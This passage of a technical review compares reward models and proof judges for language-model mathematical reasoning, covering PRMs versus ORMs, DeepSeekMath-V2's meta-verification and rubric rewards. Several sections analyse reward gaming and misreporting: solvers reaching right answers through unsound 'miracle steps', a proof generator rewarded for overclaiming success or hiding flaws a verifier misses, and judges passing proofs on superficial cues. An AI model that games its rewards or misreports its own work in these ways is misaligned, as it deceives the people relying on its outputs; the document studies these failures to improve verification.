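In a solution with T steps, the variances add up to at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to cancel, and each pair lowers the total by at most 2ρ. The expected squared error of the log score is therefore at least

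(σ² − 2kρ)T,

which grows with length as long as σ² is greater than 2kρ. With σ² = 0.04, k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.02T. That is 0.1 for five steps and 1.0 for 50, so a typical error changes the score by a factor of at least 1.4 in the short solution and 2.7 in the long one. The generative PRM has a higher bound because sampling its critiques adds noise at every step. A further theorem, with an extra assumption about variance, covers the average over several critiques.

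For ORMs, the theorem's upper limit is the variance of the random error plus the average squared systematic error. Lee and colleagues conclude this limit doesn't depend on length. But they assume the variance stays bounded as solutions get longer, and their assumptions don't prevent the systematic error from growing. The contrast between PRMs and ORMs is therefore largely built into the assumptions.

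The theorems also don't describe the PRMs in the experiments. The discriminative PRM scored each solution by its minimum step probability, as the evaluation command in the db-Lee code repository for *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* confirms, and the logarithm of a minimum is not a sum over steps. In the proof, every step probability stays above a fixed floor, so the logarithm of the minimum can't fall below the logarithm of that floor, and its random variation can't grow without limit as steps are added. A single false alarm can still give a long solution a low score under the minimum, but this is a different problem from the one in the theorem. The generative PRM's score was the probability of one final "Yes", which isn't a product of step probabilities either.

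The choice of rule made little difference. Using the product instead of the minimum changed the discriminative PRM's accuracy by less than half a point for each of the five solving models.

Another assumption is that a correct final step implies all earlier steps are correct. This rules out solutions that contain a mistake but recover from it, although Lee and colleagues present such recoveries as one reason PRMs struggle with long solutions.

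Their measurements provide more direct evidence. They grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, from one or two up to 14 or more. As the number of steps increased, the F1 scores of both PRMs fell considerably compared with those of the ORMs. They also calculated the correlation across subjects between each verifier's gain over majority voting and the average number of steps. The table shows these correlations and a second set concerning the training data.

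| Verifier | Gain and solution length | Gain and mismatch in training lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | +0.316 | +0.345 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 | +0.048 |
| Generative ORM | +0.399 | +0.082 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 | −0.625 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 14 subjects. The 95% range for the correlation with length is about −0.86 to −0.11 for the generative PRM and −0.17 to 0.77 for the generative ORM. The discriminative PRM's correlation is close to zero, although the theory predicts that longer solutions should hurt it too. Subjects with long solutions also differ in other ways, such as how much calculation they require.

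### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The other proposed cause is the training data. A critique passes the filter for the generative PRM only if it matches the label of every step it covers, which is less likely when there are more steps. If a critique matches each label 95% of the time, independently, it matches all the labels of a four-step solution 81% of the time but those of a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. The filter therefore removes a larger share of long solutions than of short ones. In the MMLU-Pro data, 28.0% of critiques passed, compared with 51.1% for the generative ORM, which needs only one match. In engineering, the figures were 13.5% and 37.0%.

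Lee and colleagues measured the resulting mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that lengths in one set would have to shift to match those in another. Before filtering, the training solutions were 0.2 steps from the test solutions. After filtering, the distance was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM. The PRM's distance ranged from 0.6 in history to 12.7 in engineering. The generative PRM did worst in the subjects with the greatest mismatch, as the second column of correlations shows.

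The mathematics results fit this explanation. There, filtering brought the generative PRM's training lengths closer to the test lengths. It also left the two generative models with nearly equal amounts of data, with 35,666 critiques for the PRM and 34,286 for the ORM, and they chose answers almost equally well. On MMLU-Pro, where the ORM had 171,780 critiques and the PRM had 94,156, the ORM was clearly better.

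Lee and colleagues tried to fix the problem by loosening the filter so that a critique of a wrong solution only had to find some error, without matching the labels step by step. Survival rose from 28.0% to 45.5% and the mismatch fell by about a third. But with 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, while the generative ORM reached 70.0%. Either the remaining mismatch causes most of the gap or something else does. Training the generative ORM only on solutions that survived the PRM's filter would help show which.

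Lee and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label. The discriminative PRM's F1 on grade-school problems was highly sensitive to this noise, and the generative PRM's was less so. They recommend ORMs when step labels are noisy, but they tested only PRMs in this experiment.

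Random flips are also simpler than automatic labelling errors, which tend to follow a pattern. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two examples from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. The PRM gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. Monte Carlo labels can thus be too lenient, and also too harsh, since the model that completes the solution may often fail from a correct step.

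On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model, relabel the training steps, and its labels replaced about 60% of the originals. The discriminative PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, and the generative PRM's from 64.3% to 64.8%. Better labels seem to help, but both PRMs stayed more than three points behind the generative ORM. The new labels may contain errors too, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from label noise.

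### Solutions that go wrong and reach the right answer

Lee and colleagues also looked at ProcessBench solutions that contain at least one wrong step but end with the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. They call these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a reasoning model identifies its own mistake. The ORMs had much higher F1 scores than the PRMs on these solutions. Increasing the base model's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

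Lee and colleagues think this happens because PRMs fail to recognise when a solution recovers from an error. A PRM learns to treat everything after an error as wrong, and a generative PRM stops at the first error, so neither is likely to credit a later correction. This could matter a great deal in deployment, because reasoning models often try an idea, reject it and start again.

However, the test counts a verdict as right if it matches whether the final answer is correct. Every solution in the set has a correct final answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. A higher score therefore means only fewer rejections, and can't show that the ORMs caught more flaws.

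Some of those rejections would have been justified. Suppose a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54, notices the slip and continues with 56. The corrected argument is sound, and a verifier should accept it. If the solver never notices, but a second slip happens to cancel the first, the answer is right but the argument is bad. Both solutions count as recoveries in this test. The square-root solution that drops x = 1 without a reason would also count if an annotator marked that line as wrong, and a verifier that missed the flaw would get credit for accepting the solution.

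The roughly 520 solutions are almost certainly the 521 that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs could find reasoning errors behind right answers. A PRM scored well on their test by locating the wrong step, but it scores well on this one by accepting the solution despite that step. A PRM that improves at one will tend to get worse at the other, which may have happened to the larger PRMs.

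The ORMs' success is even more surprising given their training labels. In mathematics, those labels marked a solution as wrong if it contained any wrong step, so the ORMs should have rejected every solution in the set.

To interpret such results, a tester would have to separate solutions that retract their error from those that never do. This distinction also requires a different definition of an error, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) limits its main analysis to reasoning without backtracking. The paper sketches an extension in which a later step can modify or delete an earlier one.

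Lee and colleagues also tested whether the ORMs had simply memorized the answers. They kept the final step of each solution, replaced all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions, and ran the ORMs again. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, and more so for the larger base model. A verifier that relied only on the answer would have given much the same verdicts as before.

This shows that the ORMs use the steps as well as the answer. It is also the closest the study comes to testing with planted global flaws, since the borrowed steps no longer support the conclusion, and the lower scores mean that the ORMs accepted fewer of these broken solutions. But borrowed steps are a much cruder flaw than an omitted case or a missing converse. A step-level grader might notice them just as easily, because they are unlikely to follow from one another or fit the problem. Lee and colleagues ran this test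 only on the ORMs.

PRMs can also be too lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that both discriminative and generative PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, in which even a wrong solution usually has many correct steps before its first error. The same PRM could therefore reject a solution whose mistake was later corrected and accept one with a plausible mistake that was never corrected.

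### Related results and limits

No one seems to have independently replicated the four-way comparison yet, though other groups could, because Lee and colleagues released their code, data and trained models. They list three limits. They trained the verifiers with supervised learning but not reinforcement learning. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged. And they gave the verifiers no tools, such as a program for checking calculations.

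Results from 2026 are mixed. *SAPO* (2026), which trains small reasoning models together with a verifier, found that its PRM often beat an ORM, especially on code. The ORM's accuracy peaked during repeated training and then tended to decline.

*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports better results with ORMs than with PRMs, but for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes rather than writing from left to right. With equal computation, sampling eight complete solutions and selecting one with an ORM gave 75.1% accuracy on GSM8K, while steering the generation with a PRM gave 65.2%. With four times the computation, the figures were 82.7% and 70.0%. Part of the gap arises because steering damages the pool of candidates, for example by making the answers less varied, so the comparison is weak evidence about which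 verifier is better at judging a finished solution.

The generative PRM's weak results also seem to conflict with those of Khalifa and colleagues, whose generative PRM was trained on only 1,000 critiques of mathematics solutions but beat discriminative verifiers trained on all of PRM800K. It did so by 8% on part of GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But those verifiers were also trained only on mathematics, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs on all 14 subjects of the main test. When Lee and colleagues restricted training to one subject at a time, both discriminative models lost a lot of accuracy and the generative ones lost little. A generative PRM may therefore have an advantage on unfamiliar subjects that disappears once discriminative models have suitable training data.

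Researchers also haven't settled how much subject-specific training a PRM needs. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as PRMs built for code. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose training a PRM to judge whether each step is coherent with its context, with less emphasis on subject knowledge. Such a PRM would be useful to compare with the generative ORM in a test with planted contradictions, because it is trained to judge how steps relate to each other.

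## Training on a verdict about the whole solution: DeepSeekMath-V2 and rubric rewards

A weakness in the verifier does more harm in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection, because the verifier's score is the reward and the solving model can learn to exploit the weakness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reinforcement learning to written proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a reference. The system, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, gives each proof a single score and separately checks the reasons for that score.

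### How the verifier learns to criticise a proof

Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website devoted to competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample on three levels:

- **1:** The proof is complete and rigorous.
- **0.5:** The logic is sound overall, but there are minor errors or omitted details.
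- **0:** The proof has a fatal error or a severe omission, or does not address the problem.

The verifier reads the problem and the complete proof, without a reference solution, and writes a critique that ends in a score. The lowest score covers at least two global flaws, omitting a case and proving the wrong statement. The prompt also requires the verifier to discuss the key steps and any doubtful ones, so it checks individual steps as well as the whole proof.

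If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A matching score earns 1, and a score one level off earns 0.5. Giving 1 to a proof that deserves 0 earns nothing, as does a response in the wrong format.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can receive it even if its critique is false. Suppose an expert gives 0 to the proof about n² + n that covers only even n. A verifier that also gives 0 but cites a nonexistent algebra mistake receives the same reward as one that identifies the missing case.

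Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the grades. A critique gets 0 if all its reported faults are false, and 0.5 if only some are false or if its score doesn't match the faults. Otherwise it gets 1. The verifier's new reward is R_score multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so the critique with the invented algebra mistake now earns 0.

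With the meta-verification reward, the average grade of the verifier's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also assigned these grades, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier adapting to that grader. Having experts grade the critiques would show how much.

Meta-verification penalises invented faults but not missed ones. Under its instructions, a critique that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Missing a fault lowers the verifier's reward only if it makes the score wrong. Suppose a proof relies on a false lemma and also omits a case. A verifier that reports the false lemma and gives a score of 0 gets the full reward even if it misses the omitted case.

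### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting faults

The generator, the model that writes the proofs, must also evaluate its own work. Shao and colleagues had found that it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They set its reward to

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verification grade of the self-assessment. A failed proof that the generator claims is perfect has s = 0 and s′ = 1, so both terms are zero. If the generator gives the same proof 0 and describes its faults accurately, the first term is still zero but the second is 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. The table works out the reward for these and other cases.

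| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Faults it reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Real | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | Real | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | Invented | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 |

Admitting a fatal fault is better than hiding it, but repairing it is worth much more.

Under this formula, the generator can earn a higher expected reward by claiming success even when it isn't very confident. Suppose a proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and is sound with probability p. Claiming that it is perfect earns 0.24p on average from the second term, while admitting failure earns at most 0.24(1 − p). Claiming success therefore earns more on average whenever p is above 1/2. If the generator could identify the real fault in only half of its failed proofs, that threshold would fall to 1/3.

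The reward also measures agreement with the verifier, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses an omitted case and scores the proof 1, a generator that also scores its proof 1 receives a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly reports the omission and scores its proof 0 receives only 0.76. Training then discourages the generator from reporting flaws that the verifier misses.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

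As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by sampling many critiques of each proof. For every critique that reports a fault, the system samples several meta-verifications and counts the critique as valid if a majority confirm it. If enough of the critiques that give the proof its lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no critique reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

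Suppose five of eight critiques find nothing wrong, two give 0.5 and one gives 0, and one valid critique at the lowest score is enough to set the label. If the meta-verifications confirm the fault behind the 0, the label is 0. If they reject it but confirm a fault behind one of the 0.5 scores, the system does not label the proof. Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with this process in their last two training rounds. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate.

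Repeated critiques help when the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If each critique has an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of 64 critiques will do so 99.9% of the time. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, more critiques make no difference. The proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept such proofs as sound.

### Search and competition results

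For the hardest problems, the system begins with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. In every round it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report faults. The generator writes one revision for each pair, which gives 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

Requiring all 64 checks to pass makes accepting a flawed proof less likely, but false alarms add up over the checks as they do over the steps of a long solution. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time. Discouraging the verifier from inventing faults is therefore useful even if it doesn't make single verdicts more accurate. Other researchers have looked for ways to repeat the checking with less compute.

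Shao and colleagues used human experts for some of their results and their own verifier for others:

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
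| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese school contest | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's final verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The competition results are good evidence that the system can write sound proofs, since people read the arguments. The in-house comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's generator had trained on scores from the same line of verifiers that judged it, which gave it an advantage over the two rival models, which had not.

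None of these results isolates the effect of judging the whole proof. Shao and colleagues did not train a step-level grader on the same proofs for comparison, and did not sort the errors their verifier caught into local and global ones. The base model, the amount of search and the written critiques could each account for much of the success. Since every critique lists the errors found in a proof, mathematicians could classify a sample of them as local or global to begin to assess how much judging the whole proof helps.

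### What later systems kept and changed

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that largely follows DeepSeek's reward design but removes the reward for self-assessment, so the weights in the formula become 1 and 0. The system relies instead on two separately trained models, which judge each proof eight times each, and accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are perfect. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

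It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifier and a separate jury of language models had both estimated a total of about 32. The whole excess came from the two problems it failed, where both gave too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model judges share a blind spot. Two proofs are too few to establish how common such errors are, but they show why agreement among many model judges is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. Independent tests of proof judges measure these errors on a larger scale.

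*AdvancedMathBench* changes meta-verification to penalize missed faults too. Its meta-verifier compares each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof, and a verifier that overlooks the fatal error loses reward even if it rejects the proof for another reason. The paper compares training with this reward to training with a reward for the verdict alone, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. The verifier trained with meta-verification rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs and accepted 66.1% of valid ones, compared with 67.3% and 65.5% for the other. DeepSeek did not find this improvement in verdicts. But the test used only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs.

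The benchmark also shows how often a verdict is right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the expert's. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 66% contained what the paper calls reasoning errors, and 22% contained structural ones, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. The paper concludes that verifiers struggle when a flaw requires global scrutiny. That may be true, but these counts don't establish it, because the reasoning category includes false claims and miscalculations as well as circular arguments. The counts also cover only the invalid proofs the model accepted, so they don't show which kinds of flaw it was most likely to catch.

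In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on a yes-or-no verdict for each proof and put most of their effort into the data. They took problems and human proofs from OlympiadBench, the Putnam, the US olympiad and students' scripts. Several language models then wrote new proofs, rephrased existing ones or replaced missing passages. Three models judged each proof, five times in all, and it was kept only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of source, writing method and model, and discarded combinations in which they disagreed with the models too often. This left 20,904 training examples. The method is cheap, but requiring unanimity removes proofs with flaws that only some of the models notice.

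Yang and colleagues also give a rough breakdown by error type, based on 97 flawed proofs. Training raised their 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.8% on incomplete logic, from 41.3% to 55.6% on made-up conclusions, and from 53.3% to 61.7% on unjustified assumptions. Incomplete logic is the category closest to a global flaw, and its gain was about the same as for made-up conclusions, which a grader can often spot within a single step. On this small sample, training on whole-proof verdicts seems to have made the model a better checker in general.

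By contrast, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) returned to step labels. A language model writes each step both in words and in Lean, and Lean's check of the formal version provides most of the label for the written one. The verifier's reward weights correct step labels at 0.7 and the verdict on the proof at 0.3.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Final-answer rewards remain common for problems that have a short answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what models learn from them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to produce right answers, and had four annotators examine its solutions to 170 problems. The annotators found six ways in which an unsound solution reached the right answer:

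| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumps to the right result without deriving it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
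| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

In one example of a miracle step, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line. A strict step-wise grader should reject that line because nothing before it supports 73. Neglected preconditions are closer to global flaws. The square-root solution that drops x = 1 without giving a reason probably falls into this category.

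Numerical coincidences can be harder to see. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undoes the three operations one at a time but counts each operation as a round, so it reverses two rounds instead of six. It still gets the right answer, (−7, −1), and full marks from a final-answer reward, because two rounds always return a point to its starting position.

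Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from answers the model already has access to. They had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with the model having memorised some answers before this training but, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prove it.

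### A marking scheme for each problem

DeepSeek's verifier applies the same general rules to every proof. Mang and colleagues instead use a rubric, a ten-point marking scheme for a single problem. They prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to write the rubric with specific criteria that are fair to any valid method. They leave out problems that Gemini gets wrong.

The prompt includes a rubric for proving that four points form a square. The rubric gives one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying the properties the strategy needs, and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square.

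A rubric can deal with omissions directly by requiring the necessary lines. For √(x + 3) = x − 3, it could reserve two points for substituting both candidates into the original equation, and the five-line solution would lose them. This works only if Gemini's rubric includes the step that a solver leaves out.

Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a copy of Qwen3-4B learned to reproduce those scores. Like DeepSeek's verifier, this rubric reward model gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the target. Mang and colleagues manually checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low.

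### Rubric rewards against final-answer rewards

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the base model on the same set of about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the other received the rubric score for its whole solution. They then sampled many solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition, and had Gemini judge the reasoning. The table shows how often at least one of 1,024 samples succeeded. The first row combines their verified results with the gaps they report.

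| Success on AIME 2024 | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning, according to Gemini | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The 35.9-point gain in the second row reflects two changes. The rubric-trained model found right answers to many more problems, and it had an accepted argument for about 75% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 46% for the other model.

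Gemini had also written the rubrics and scored the training data, so it was not an independent judge. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 solutions. It rejected 17% of the solutions people considered sound and accepted 3% of those they considered unsound, and it showed no sign of favouring the rubric-trained model. But false acceptances add up when a problem counts as solved if Gemini accepts even one of 1,024 solutions. If a problem had 40 unsound solutions with right answers, and Gemini had an independent 3% chance of accepting each, it would accept at least one of them 70% of the time.

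The human verdicts also suggest a smaller effect on ordinary samples. People judged 38% of the answer-trained model's solutions unsound (152 of 403), compared with 33% of the rubric-trained model's (153 of 457). This difference could be due to chance.

The types of flaw changed more clearly. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. This shift towards less serious errors could explain why the overall share of unsound solutions changed so little. However, the counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so some of the apparent reduction could come from flaws that the rubrics fail to detect.

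Mang and colleagues also compared their reward model with a step-level one, which DeepSeek did not do. The rubric reward model reached an F1 of 0.693 at detecting unsound solutions with right answers, compared with 0.381 for an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM and 0.549 for a Qwen3-4B model that they prompted with the six types of flaw. Unlike the other two, the rubric reward model was trained on Gemini's scores and had a rubric from Gemini for each problem, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of judging the whole solution from the benefit of Gemini's help.

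Mang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say that the obvious control, using Gemini without rubrics, would cost too much. They estimate about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, which assumes scoring every step of ten 20-step solutions. Scoring each complete solution once would take about ten calls, and their method already has Gemini score complete solutions to create the training data. Repeating that stage without the rubrics would show how much of the advantage comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini.

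## How reliable judges of complete proofs are

Most tests of proof judges measure whether a judge agrees with experts about which proofs are sound. Fewer measure whether the judge finds the actual error in a flawed proof, or whether a step-level grader would have found the same error.

### How close judges come to experts' marks

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for comparing the marks that models and experts give to proofs. It contains 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam. Three models from 2025 each wrote one proof per problem, giving 435 proofs.

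Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions. The scheme for one polynomial problem gives 2 of its 7 points for proving a lemma, and caps the mark at 5 if that proof is flawed and at 3 if the argument stops halfway. Five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience then marked the proofs from 0 to 7, using the scheme as a guide but giving credit for other valid approaches. 41% of the proofs were marked by more than one expert, and those marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

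Ma and colleagues then asked six models to mark the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows the average distance, in points, between the experts' marks and those of four of the models.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
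| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme brought every judge's scores closer to the experts' scores than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3, by an amount within the margin of error. With neither, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many.

The scheme helps partly because it shows the judge what these experts were looking for. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated scheme for the same problem, o3's marks differed more from the experts'. A judge in ordinary use won't have the scheme that a future expert will apply, so its error would probably be larger than in the table.

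The best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which is given the marking scheme and the reference solution each time. Its mark was within one point of the experts' 77.7% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that it sometimes missed global flaws. It rewarded some proofs that resembled the marking scheme even though their central claims were false, and it treated broken reductions, in which solving the simpler problem doesn't solve the original one, as minor gaps in justification.

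Judges may also favour their own proofs. Gemini overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, but slightly underscored o3's. The o3 judge did not overscore its own proofs.

IMO-GradingBench is a larger dataset, with 1,000 proofs and human marks from 0 to 7. It is part of the benchmark suite in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which also reports a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between an automatic proof grader's marks and experts' marks. That correlation is strong, but it doesn't measure constant bias, so a judge that gave every proof exactly one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

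### Judging one proof and choosing among several

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025; later presented at ICML 2026) compared two ways of judging proofs. In single-proof judging, the model reads one proof and gives a verdict or mark, often several times, and the system averages the results. In comparative selection, the model reads two or more proofs together and picks the best one.

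Comparing proofs always produces a winner, even if every candidate is wrong. It can also take fewer model calls than judging proofs one at a time. With 16 candidates, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons and a tournament of all pairs takes 120, while judging each proof 32 times takes 512 calls. Mahdavi and colleagues found that whether the all-pairs tournament or single-proof judging worked better depended on the model and dataset.

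A knockout can be combined with repeated single-proof judging, so that the knockout reduces the candidates to a short list and the judging picks from it. Reducing 256 proofs to 16 and judging each of those 32 times takes 752 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging all 256 that many times. On one difficult problem from the 2025 US olympiad, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while the knockout alone never did. This was the only proof problem tested, so the result is preliminary.

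The two studies seem to disagree about whether a seven-point scale helps with selection. In Ma and colleagues' test, o3 chose among 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those of a judge that could only say "correct" or "incorrect". Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Mahdavi and colleagues instead counted how often the chosen proof was essentially correct, and found no consistent advantage for the seven-point scale. In Ma and colleagues' test, only 14 of the 29 problems had an essentially correct proof among the candidates. On the other 15, finer marks can help a judge find the least flawed proof, which raises the average score but not the number of essentially correct choices.

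A judge can also do well on a mixed set of proofs but fail seriously on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two of the hardest problems from the same olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. If a solver almost never succeeds, most of its proofs that such a judge accepts will be wrong.

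### Does training teach a judge to find errors?

A judge can agree with experts by relying on cues unrelated to the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. Their rule accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three hyphens and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It matched the human verdict 65% of the time, compared with 61% for the language model GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections.

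For this reason, they also tested judges on solutions to 19 hard problems with known numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. A judge that accepts a solution with a wrong answer has made a mistake. Accepting solutions at random would give a precision (the share of accepted solutions that are right) of 50%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, under three prompts. The general prompt comes from ProcessBench, the OPC prompt gives rules for grading proofs, and the strict prompt, called GIMO, requires rigorous justification of every step. The last two rows show the model after reinforcement learning on about 3,000 OPC proofs, which rewarded it for matching the human verdict.

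| Judge | Precision on proofs | Sound proofs accepted | Precision on final answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| OPC prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| GIMO prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| OPC prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| GIMO prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

Switching from the OPC prompt to the GIMO prompt more than doubled precision on proofs, as did training with the OPC prompt. But training raised precision on final answers by only about two points, which is within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold, without getting better at checking the mathematics.

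The figures support the part of the claim about the threshold. They imply that before training, the judge with the OPC prompt accepted about 67% of solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong answers. After training, it accepted 17% and 10%. Training made it much stricter but only slightly better at telling the two groups apart. The untrained model with the GIMO prompt behaves much like this trained judge, and training with that prompt slightly worsened its overall score on proofs.

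The claim about style is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not examine the reasons the judge gave. Meta-verification of the judge's critiques would test it more directly. The final-answer problems also differ from the training proofs, so a real improvement on proofs might not have carried over to those problems.

The benefit of a marking scheme also varied. It raised untrained Qwen3-30B's precision under the OPC prompt from 39% to 61% on ProofBench proofs, but by less than two percentage points on a set of recent competition proofs. It also raised precision on final answers to 92%, but that scheme was just the right answer, so the judge only had to compare two numbers.

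### Small models and specialised prompts

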